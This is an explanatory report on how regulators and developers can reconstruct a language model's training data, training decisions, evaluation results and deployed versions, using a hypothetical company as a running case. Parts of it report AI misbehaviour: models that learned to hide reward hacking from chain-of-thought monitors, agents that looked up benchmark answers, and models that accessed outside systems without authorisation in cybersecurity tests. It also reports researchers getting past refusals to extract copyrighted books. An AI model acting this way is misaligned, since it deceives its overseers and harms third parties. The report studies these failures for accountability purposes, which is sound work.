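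*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers one reply to this argument, a method that can be added to existing tests and guarantees a limit on the expected share of hits that are false. Zhang and colleagues would presumably answer that any such guarantee still needs comparable non-members, which are hard to find. Banaei and colleagues applied a standard procedure for limiting false discoveries to 5%. With one threshold for all types of text, the standard statistic then identified no members, even when half the documents were members.

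A developer can sometimes do the retraining, which is a better reply to Zhang and colleagues' objection. Banaei and colleagues got 92% of the benefit of their ideal reference from a second official run that used the same data in a different order. If Tamarisk still had its code and most of its data, it could repeat the last stage of training without the forum and use the result as a reference. But a company with records that good would rarely need the test. The objection therefore applies most strongly to outsiders and to developers who have lost nearly all their records, who also need the test most.

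Zhang and colleagues do accept tests that compare a randomly chosen item with others that could have been chosen instead. A forum could hide a random nine-digit number in its pages before anyone crawls them. Later, a tester compares the model's score for that number with its scores for 999 other random numbers. If the model had not trained on the hidden number, the chance of that number ranking in the top ten would be at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%, whatever else was in the training data. Watermarks, which slightly favour certain randomly chosen words throughout a text, work on the same principle. Both methods require the owner of the text to act before training begins.

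### Extracting memorised text

The other evidence Zhang and colleagues accept is a long passage of the original text in the model's output. In the usual experiment, a tester gives the model 50 tokens from a document and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. The chance of an exact match is the product of the 50 tokens' probabilities. Even if each were 90%, the model would produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts, so a long exact match is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the text.

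Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. They slid a 100-token window through each book, used the first 50 tokens as the prompt, and counted the other 50 as extracted if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing them. To check for false positives, they tested a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had even a one in a quadrillion chance of appearing.

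Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost completely. Passages it would produce at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues got the model to generate nearly the whole book in order from its first few words, with only small differences. Access to the weights made this easier because it let them calculate probabilities directly and control how the model chose each word.

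Commercial chat models are harder to test because testers see only the answers and companies train the models to refuse requests for memorized text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four such models in August and September 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, but reproduced 95.8% and 4.0% of it after the researchers overcame the refusals. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less of the book.

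A successful extraction shows that the text was in the training data, but not which file it came from. Microsoft's developers didn't train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could continue a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those passages were quotations that appear all over the internet, from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. If Tamarisk's model reproduced a post from the patients' forum, the company would still have to rule out other websites that had copied the post.

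When extraction fails, the tester learns almost nothing about whether the text was in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on a pirate collection that included both Harry Potter and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Yet with the same method, Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*. Popular books appear in many copies and excerpts online, which probably explains much of the difference. Results also depend on prompt length. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from the same model with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

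Hayes and colleagues tested whether documents that membership inference detects can also be extracted. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores, 713 had been in the training data, but the researchers couldn't extract any of those 713 with reasonable effort. Even for the easiest one, a tester would need over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An ordinary forum post that appeared online once is more like these documents than like Harry Potter, so Tamarisk shouldn't offer its model's failure to reproduce forum posts as proof that it never used the forum.

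### Estimating the data mixture from the tokenizer

A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can help answer broader questions about the data, such as how much of it was computer code or Spanish. Developers commonly build a tokenizer by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The finished tokenizer includes the list of merges in order, which ranks the pairs by how common they were in the text used to build it.

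*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the tokenizer's ordered list of merges to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in its training data. As a simplified example, suppose the data contains only English and Spanish, and "th" makes up 3% of letter pairs in English and 0.5% in Spanish, while "de" makes up 1% in English and 2.5% in Spanish. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "de", then "th" must have been at least as common in the mixture, which is possible only if at least half the text was English. Each further merge adds a similar condition, and thousands of them together narrow the possible proportions to a small range.

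The method needs only samples of each type of text and the tokenizer, which many companies publish even if they keep the weights secret. In controlled tests, Hayase and colleagues accurately recovered known mixtures. They estimated that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect individual datasets. Tokenizers suit this purpose because they take little compute to build, so testers can make their own reference versions.

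However, a tokenizer may have been trained on different text from the model. Developers can build a tokenizer from a small sample, keep it for several generations of models, or take one from another company. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending one of OpenAI's. If Tamarisk had done something similar, the merge list would mostly reflect another company's data. A mixture estimate also can't identify an individual forum as a source, although it could expose a false claim that a model was trained only on English.

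### Descent from another model and the order of the data

A developer that builds on someone else's model inherits the effects of that model's training data. Its documentation, like the EU's training summaries, may cover only what the developer added. It is therefore useful to test whether one model descends from another.

Training starts from random weights, so two separately trained models should not resemble each other unit by unit, even if they behave alike. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models are related. Rearranging the internal units of a layer doesn't change what a model does, as long as their connections move with them. If two models are unrelated, one model's original arrangement should match the other model no better than a random rearrangement would. A tester makes, say, 999 rearranged copies and measures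 how similar each is to the other model. If the models are unrelated, the chance that the original is more similar than all the copies is 1 in 1,000.

Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. The test requires the weights of both models, and a dishonest developer could defeat the simple version by rearranging the units. The researchers also designed a second test that still works on models disguised this way, but it doesn't give exact probabilities. Neither test shows which model came first or whether both descend from a third, so the tester also needs release dates or other records.

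*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data instead. A palimpsest is a manuscript with new writing over older, partly erased text, and models tend to retain recent training examples better than early ones. If a developer shuffled its data at random and kept a record of the order, a tester can check whether a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to examples from later in the run. A model with no connection to that run should show no such pattern, because the order was random. As with the hidden numbers, the developer's random choice lets the tester calculate the false positive rate.

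The tester needs the recorded order of the training data and the suspect model's probabilities, but not its weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong in an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. The pattern may be weaker in some kinds of training. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents from early in a training stage were almost as detectable at the end as later ones, because the software changed the weights less and less as the stage went on. The early documents therefore started with a stronger effect, which made up for most of the extra time they had to fade.

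A developer could also use this test on its own model. If Tamarisk has kept the data order from one of its training runs, it could show that the released weights came from that run and not from another with a similar name. Cryptographic proofs of training aim to show something similar but need preparation before the run. Both methods depend on a record that the developer has to make at the time of the run. The data order is easy to save, since this may require only the list of files, the shuffling code and its random seed.

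### Tracing distillation

Developers often use distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. A reviewer may want to know which teacher a company used, because the teacher's owner forbids distillation or because the teacher was known to have faults.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, calculate how probable each sentence in a distilled model's answers is under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled model itself. If the teacher gives a sentence a much higher probability than the original student does, they attribute it to the teacher. If the teacher and the original student give it similar probabilities but the distilled model's is clearly different, usually higher, they conclude that distillation strengthened a habit the student already had. In three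 open models, these two types together accounted for more than 70% of sentences on average.

The method was designed to explain how distillation works, and it was applied to models whose teachers were already public. An investigator would have to guess the teacher, get its token probabilities, and have a copy of the student from before distillation. Even then, a high score might only mean that the suspected teacher's output resembles the real teacher's. A fair test would also score several models that the company certainly didn't use, for comparison.

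If the training examples survive without a label naming their author, an investigator can try to identify the author from the writing. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven language models had written a text about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original texts, but only 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company reports. Guessing would give about 14%. Developers routinely clean and reword machine-written training data, so the lower figures may be more realistic.

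After the style rewrite, even a version of the classifier that could abstain named a single wrong model for 41% of the texts. All the machine-written texts were still easy to distinguish from Armstrong's human examples. A reviewer may therefore be able to establish that a dataset came from some language model, but should treat the name of the model as a lead to check against invoices and server logs.

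### What the weights cannot show

Neither these methods nor a replay of the training run can show who approved the reward change in April 2025, or why. Tamarisk might compare checkpoints from before and after the change and find that the model began to agree with users more often, but the comparison wouldn't show whether anyone had predicted this.

Data can also leave no detectable trace in the model. Posts that Tamarisk collected and then filtered out had no effect on the weights, although the regulator may still care that the company collected them. The effect of posts that did reach the model may have faded. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents from the first sixth of the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. A developer can therefore sometimes use its model to show that a text was in the training data, but can't prove a text's absence this way.

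If a company deletes the weights, hardly any of these tests remain possible. A tokenizer or some saved answers might survive, but nobody can run a new document through the model. Outsiders can lose access much earlier. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in November 2025, about ten weeks after their experiments, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product. Tamarisk still has its released weights and a few checkpoints, and should keep them until the inquiry ends, even if no customer still uses the model.

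## Can training decisions and the reasons for them be recovered?

Tamarisk has to search its files and ask its staff before it can tell the regulator who approved the reward change in April 2025 and why. The files will probably show what changed, but they will contain an approval only if the company requires people to use software to approve changes, and a reason only if someone entered one.

### Rebuilding what the team did

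To work out how a training run went, an engineer needs the code, the settings, the data and its order, and every stop and restart. The code history, which most teams manage with Git, records each saved change with a short message. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow, stores the settings, scores and output files of each run. The computing cluster's job logs record when each job started and ended, on which machines, and often with what command.

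An engineer can join these records by working backwards from the released model. At Tamarisk, the engineer would compute the hash of the released weights and look for a run whose final checkpoint has the same hash. The tracker may show which version of the code that run used, and comparing that version with the previous one gives the old and new reward settings. The job logs show whether the run stopped and continued with different settings. To recover the order of the data, the engineer needs the shuffling code, its inputs, and a record of any data that a restart skipped.

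The records of a training run can easily differ from what actually ran. If someone starts a run with edits they haven't saved to the code history, the version named in the tracker isn't quite the code that ran. A setting typed on the command line can override the one in the settings file, so the file may not show the value used. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes similar losses earlier in the process. Teams prepare datasets through many improvised steps and set up their machines with commands typed in no fixed order, and they can't retrace those steps or commands exactly later.

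MLflow2PROV, a free tool that Marius Schlegel and Kai-Uwe Sattler published in 2023, can combine a project's Git and MLflow records after the fact. An engineer gives it the location of the Git history and MLflow server, and it produces one graph in a standard format that links each file to the activity that produced it. The graph can only be as complete as those two sources, so it won't include an edit nobody saved, a decision made in a meeting, or a job that ran outside MLflow.

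According to the tool's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mlflow2prov*, users have to modify MLflow in two places before the tool can read deleted model versions. Entries for these versions can therefore still exist in the tracker's storage, but an ordinary export leaves them out and reviewers could easily overlook them. A reviewer who wants to know which models a team tried and dropped should ask for these entries specifically. The tool can also replace people's names with pseudonyms, which protects staff but hides who made each change.

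Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore's *yProv4ML* (2025) presents a tool that keeps records during the training run instead. Once an engineer adds one line of code at the start of the training program and another at the end, the tool automatically saves some details of the software environment. It saves settings, scores, datasets and checkpoints only if the engineer adds more lines to log them. In the example program, the engineer has to log even how the training images are rotated. The tool has worked on more than 500 chips at once, so large runs aren't an obstacle in principle.

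yProv4ML can't recover anything from a run that finished before the team installed it. Padovani and colleagues also plan to capture every command typed at the console, with its output, and any unsaved differences in the code. That would close some of the gaps that MLflow2PROV leaves. They write that nobody can yet repeat an experiment from the tool's saved file alone.

Both tools describe what happened but not why. *Building Bridges in Research* (Dass, 2025) describes a system that exports "justification information" along with each run's data, settings and software. Such a field contains a reason only if someone writes one.

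### Notes that engineers wrote at the time

A note about a decision is most useful if its author wrote it before knowing the outcome. A well-known collection of such notes is the logbook Meta published with its language model OPT-175B in May 2022. Engineers training the model on 992 chips wrote dated entries about what had gone wrong, what they suspected, and what they were going to try.

The engineers had many problems to record. According to Meta's paper on the model, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, also rose sharply several times. The engineers found they could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

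An investigator with only the job logs could see that one job stopped and another started from an older checkpoint with a lower learning rate. The investigator might guess that something had gone wrong, but couldn't tell which warning signs the engineers were watching or which other remedies they had considered. The logbook is limited too, because engineers wrote it to keep the run going. It records the reasons for restarts much better than the reasons for choosing the training data or releasing the model.

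Marin, an open project started by researchers at Stanford University, asks people to explain an experiment before they run it. They first open a public issue, a discussion page on the code-hosting site GitHub, and state what they want to find out. They then submit the code for others to review, and after the run they post the results on the same page, including disappointing ones.

This order makes the stated reason more credible, because the author couldn't have fitted it to the result. GitHub supplies the date, so nobody has to trust the project's own timestamps. The review also shows which account accepted the code. But an issue contains only the reasons its author is willing to publish, and a company with trade secrets would have to keep its issues private. If Tamarisk had kept such issues, one from April 2025 would state what the team expected to achieve by giving users' ratings more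 weight, and the comments might include an objection.

### Training that differed from the plan

Developers sometimes discover months later that they trained a model in a way they didn't intend. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed versions of the same mistake, which involved the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs of cheating. If the reward in training also depends on it, a model may learn to stop mentioning the cheating while continuing to cheat. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore try to hide it from the graders, the programs or models that assign the reward.

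*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small existing run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) became 26% more common, while words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end.

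In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from the grader's view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the penalty a convincing explanation for the decline, which might otherwise have come from longer training alone.

The analysis depended on records that many teams would consider disposable. To compare the start of the run with the end, Google needed the model's solutions and reasoning from both points, or old checkpoints that could generate new samples. With only the final weights, it could have measured how often the model hacked silently, but not whether that rate had changed. It also needed the settings of both runs to know that the runs were comparable.

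A reviewer would also want the detection rules, because the published percentages measure different things. If hacks increased by 26%, in line with the suspicious features, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The model mentioned 888 of the first 1,000 and would have mentioned 63.6% of the 1,260, or about 801. The number of openly mentioned hacks would have fallen by only 10%, although the vocabulary of hacking fell by 61%. Both figures can be right, but someone who had only the percentages could easily confuse them.

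OpenAI discovered that graders had been able to read the models' reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's account, explains that staff built a system to detect this automatically and then ran it on previous training runs. Such a search is possible only if the company has kept enough of the old runs to see what the graders received.

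OpenAI then checked whether the mistake had done any damage. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards. Its score for how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on that score. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes (individual attempts at a task from which the model learns).

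Redwood Research mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but it described a scenario that the evidence couldn't rule out. If the model had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had penalized it only in those episodes, the model could have learned to omit such remarks while its overall score stayed the same. To judge how likely this was, Redwood needed to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which the company treats as a trade secret. OpenAI staff said they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their justification.

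OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but the reviewer wrote that the account would still not convince a reader who suspected the company of cherry-picking evidence. A developer can therefore reconstruct its training quite well, and outsiders may still have to trust its account because they don't see the records behind it.

At Anthropic, the same type of error went unnoticed for longer. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company disclosed in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that graders had seen the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate mistake, which Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release), had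 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

Redwood Research suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of the examples contain the error, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would find the smaller error, which occurs at a rate of 0.01%, only about 1% of the time. Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a saved episode and checks whether the reward changes. A company could run this test years later if it had kept the grader and some episodes.

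An older Anthropic model, Opus 4, shows why reviewers also need a record of what the developer intended. Graders saw its reasoning too, but apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluator, later clarified this. Opus 4's technical records could show that graders read the reasoning, but whether that was an error depends on what Anthropic had decided beforehand. If nobody wrote the decision down, a developer could later describe a deliberate choice as an accident, or the reverse.

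The disclosures also contain much more detail about the extent of the errors than about their causes. Redwood Research thinks several Anthropic teams may have built training tasks in parallel with no one responsible for checking all of them, but calls this speculation. It also expects such mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI.

### Names and reasons under court order

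Companies volunteered those accounts, but in *Kadrey v. Meta* and four related suits in a federal court in California, authors and publishers are using court orders to find out who at Meta decided to download pirated books and how staff did it. Part of the dispute concerns BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file can also upload pieces of it to others, or "seed" it. If Meta seeded the books, the plaintiffs could accuse it of distributing them as well as copying them.

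The authors want Meta's command histories, files that record the commands someone typed on a computer. These could show exactly how an employee downloaded a collection and with what settings. PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026) summarises a joint report to the court on 6 October 2026. In that report, the authors say that the court has twice ordered Meta to hand over these files and that the company has produced none from its servers. They say that Meta instead gave them Amazon cloud logs for two employees and limited its search to "reasonably accessible" servers, although the orders contain no such limit.

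Meta said it had searched the available devices and backups of four of the six named employees and handed over what it found. It said it was finishing the fifth employee's and would search the sixth's. It also said it hadn't found command histories for the downloads to the cloud, but had produced logs that show the commands used and was still searching its servers. The authors asked the court to make Meta state in writing whether and when anyone had deleted such files. Meta replied that the existing orders don't require this. The court hadn't ruled on the request when PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright suits against AI companies, summarised the report.

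Both sides may be partly right about the evidence. If the cloud logs contain every command, the authors can learn what staff did without the original history files. But an incomplete log could omit the command that turned seeding on or off. A missing history file also doesn't prove that anyone destroyed it, since many systems keep only the most recent commands. This is a reason to copy such files as soon as a lawsuit begins. The authors say Meta did its largest BitTorrent downloads in spring 2024, when the case was already under way.

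PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) summarises an order that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson issued on 19 October 2026. On a motion by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, Hixson told Meta to identify every person who made, authorised or approved a decision to obtain a pirate collection containing the publisher's works. Meta must name whoever approved the acquisition of LibGen within FAIR, its AI research group, and whoever approved resuming a download from another pirate library, Anna's Archive. It must also name everyone who took part in a discussion before one engineer began using BitTorrent, and the people who decided whether and how to seed.

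Hixson specified that group decisions count. This matters because "the team agreed" is often an honest description but almost useless to an investigator. A list of participants shows whose messages to search and whom to question. The list alone doesn't give their reasons, which may have differed. Hixson also refused to give the *Kadrey* authors more time for depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial.

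Meta must explain to three other plaintiffs how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated material that it deleted on or about 13 July 2023, and what it did with downloaded works that it never used for training. Nobody can search the deleted files, so Meta has to rely on surviving logs, messages and memories. The quality of the explanation will depend on whether those sources include the name of the collection and the method of download. Even a good account of how Meta acquired the material wouldn't explain why Meta deleted it.

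The plaintiffs can get names this way because a court can punish a company for ignoring an order. A regulator with similar powers could ask Tamarisk who discussed the reward change and refuse to accept "the post-training team" as an answer. But if the participants have forgotten, even a company forced to answer can only list the people who were probably there.

### Anthropic's halted run

In August 2026, Anthropic gave a court an unusually specific account of an old training decision in its answer to a suit by the author Daniel Gilbert. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) summarises the answer. Anthropic says it used books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror in research runs from 2021 to late 2022. It says that in October 2022 it stopped a run, removed those books from the data, and started again, at a cost of about $5 million. It also says that the new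 run produced Claude 1, and that it trained no publicly released model on text from LibGen.

This account covers which models the books went into, which the list of works in *Bartz* could not show. But it is a defendant's statement, made almost four years after the event in a case where it helps the company, and no court has tested it. A reviewer with access to Anthropic's files could check much of it. Job logs should show one run that stopped in October 2022 and another that began soon afterwards. The two runs' lists of training files should differ by the pirated books. Computing bills could support the stated cost, and a chain of checkpoints could connect the second run to Claude 1. The reviewer would need the data lists for all other released models to confirm that none of them used LibGen text.

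The files would be much less useful for determining why Anthropic removed the books. Staff might have worried about the law, objected to piracy, or expected customers to object. Each reason would leave the same two lists and the same bill, but could affect a lawsuit differently. If staff had concluded that the downloads were illegal, a plaintiff could use this as evidence that the company knew it was breaking the law. If they were only being cautious, the company could present the restart as good conduct.

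A company that uses its reasons to justify a decision may have to reveal confidential legal advice, as OpenAI found with its deleted book datasets. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to describe what it did but not why, even if the reason is well documented.

### Inferring a reason without messages or witnesses

If Tamarisk had no messages about its reward change and nobody left to ask, its technical files would still support some inferences. For example, if the tracker showed three trial runs with different weights for users' ratings, and the team chose the run that users liked best, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the team wanted higher ratings.

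Learning why a team trained a chatbot on user feedback is much harder than learning that it did. The engineers may have thought that users were good judges of an answer, or managers may have wanted people to spend more time with the chatbot. Both explanations would lead to the same trial runs and the same code change, so more logs of this kind would hardly help reviewers tell which is right, while one sentence in an email could settle the question.

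Technical files are better evidence of what people knew than of why they acted. Suppose an evaluation from early April showed that the new reward made the model agree with users' mistakes more often, and the server's access log showed that the launch manager's account opened the results. The manager would find it hard to claim that no warning existed. If a tracker that normally holds every evaluation has none on this subject, probably nobody ran one. For a regulator deciding whether Tamarisk was careful enough, whether anyone tested for the problem or saw a warning may matter more than the motive for going ahead.

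Files can also show an approval whose meaning is unclear. Many code-hosting programs require a second person to accept a change, and record that person's account name and the time. A colleague who accepts new reward settings may have checked only that the program runs, and may have had no authority to decide how the model should treat its users. To interpret the approval, a reviewer needs the company's rules on who could approve what in April 2025, and some evidence that staff followed them.

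Reasons that shaped a decision but did not change the code or tests are usually lost once the messages are gone and the people have left. This includes most objections, since an engineer who argued unsuccessfully against a change may have left no trace in the software. Commit messages, review comments and tickets are partial substitutes, and are worth reading closely because they often contain a brief explanation.

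Tamarisk has deleted the relevant chat messages, but other evidence may survive. It can read the review comments on the April change, search email and calendars for the meeting where the team discussed it, and ask outside contractors whether they kept copies of any correspondence. It should interview the remaining engineer and try to reach the two who left, questioning each separately before showing them the others' answers. Later events may have coloured their memories. If none of them remembers the reason, Tamarisk can still tell the regulator what changed, when, and from whose account, and it should state plainly that it doesn't know why.

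## Can old test results and past deployed versions be recovered?

Tamarisk's regulator also asked how the company obtained the 94% refusal rate in its launch document, and which version of the model answered users on 14 August 2025. In principle, Tamarisk could answer both questions from files, without relying on anyone's memory. But a test score and a chatbot's answer both depend on software and settings as well as the weights, and Tamarisk has kept the weights more carefully than the software and settings.

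### What determines a score

To repeat a test, an engineer needs the original questions and also has to know:

- the checkpoint that the team tested, which may not be the one it released;
- the prompt format, meaning the exact text around each question, including any worked examples;
- the version of the evaluation harness, since an update can change how it builds prompts or reads answers;
- the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one;
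- the tools and agent software that the model could use;
- the number of attempts at each question, and how the team combined them;
- the grader, which is often another language model with its own version and instructions.

The number of attempts alone can change a score a lot. Suppose Tamarisk's model has a 94% chance of refusing any given harmful request. If the team sent each request once, the score would be about 94%. If it sent each request five times and counted it as refused only when the model refused every time, the score would be 0.94⁵, or about 73%.

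Agent software can matter even more. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of evaluation results that includes scores on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42.2% of the tasks with the benchmark's own agent software and 77.8% with Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 did better with the benchmark's software, solving 51.1% against 42.2% with Claude Code. Because the better software differed between the two models, an engineer who doesn't know which one the team used can't apply a standard correction.

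In the best-known case of a disputed score, Hugging Face's public leaderboard in 2023 showed Meta's LLaMA 65B scoring far below the figure in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how staff ran the same model through three public programs for measuring MMLU performance. It scored 63.6% with the exam creators' code, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM harness, and 48.8% with the harness from the research group EleutherAI.

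The three programs used slightly different prompts and different methods for determining the model's answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM had the model write its answer and checked whether it wrote the right letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including the text after the letter. The choice of program also affected the ranking, since LLaMA 65B scored higher than Falcon 40B on the first two programs and lower on the third.

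EleutherAI then changed its harness to match the original code. Someone who later repeated the test with "the EleutherAI harness" would probably get about 64%, and might wrongly conclude that the leaderboard's 48.8% was a mistake or a lie. Hugging Face avoided this problem by publishing the exact version identifier for the code of all three programs.

Developers often publish too little for others to reproduce their test results. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google reported an MMLU score of 71.8% for a Gemini model, while outside researchers got 65.22% with the same number of worked examples. It adds that many developers don't describe their prompts well enough for anyone to recreate them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds differences in prompts and sampling settings even for GPQA-Diamond, a science test with a simple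 setup.

Sometimes even the name of the measure is ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers calculate it by averaging the prediction error over the text's length. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total error gives Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 5.47 if length is counted in tokens and 8.79 if it is counted in words. If a launch document gives only "perplexity: 8.8", a reviewer can't tell whether a later result of 5.5 is an improvement.

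### Keeping the full results

A reviewer can avoid most of this reconstruction if the developer saved the test's complete output. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a free tool for running AI tests that writes a log for every run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the task, the model's name, the sampling settings, and every question with its answer and score. An engineer can also start a new run with settings exported from an old log.

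Inspect writes a log even when a run fails, and a retry produces a new file instead of replacing the old one. If the company keeps the whole folder, a reviewer can count the attempts before the published score. When staff correct a score with Inspect's editing function, the old value stays in the log, and they can add their name and a reason. However, other programs can also rewrite the log, so this history covers only edits made through that function.

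Two of Inspect's default settings could make a test harder to reconstruct later. It saves the log in a subfolder of whatever folder the engineer was working in, which may be on a laptop. To save space, it also keeps the raw messages between harness and model only for the first few calls and for errors, so if the harness garbled a prompt halfway through the run, the evidence might be missing.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* shows that complete logs can reveal problems that scores alone would not. Its team ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. When the team searched the logs with a language model, it found that one agent's software had leaked test data to the agent, and it withdrew that agent's results. It also found agents that looked up benchmark answers online.

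Searches of old logs can miss files, though. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of past cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached the real internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering files for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no others as severe.

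Anthropic already had the evidence of the January incident when it first searched, but the search didn't cover the files that contained it. An external reviewer who is told that a search found nothing should therefore ask how the company chose what to search.

Batzner and colleagues are trying to put results from all sources, including harness logs, leaderboards and papers, into one format. By May 2026 their database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. To correct an accepted record, contributors add a new one that points to the original instead of overwriting it. In 98% of the rows, the source doesn't identify the service that ran the model. Only 23% of rows give the temperature when each of the 31 source formats counts equally. A common format helps people find such gaps, but it can't recover the missing details of past tests.

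### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even an engineer who has every setting may get different answers to the same prompt from the same model. At temperatures above zero this is expected, since the program chooses tokens partly at random. On most services the answers also vary at temperature zero, even though the program then always takes the most probable token.

The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so it ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

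Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that a model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because of how servers group requests. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. To run fast, its software divides the long sums inside the model differently depending on the batch size, which changes the order of the additions and can change the answer. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers had commonly attributed the variation to the chips, in which thousands of small processors work at once and may finish in an unpredictable order.

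The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

Thinking Machines sent an open model with 235 billion weights the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At that point 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

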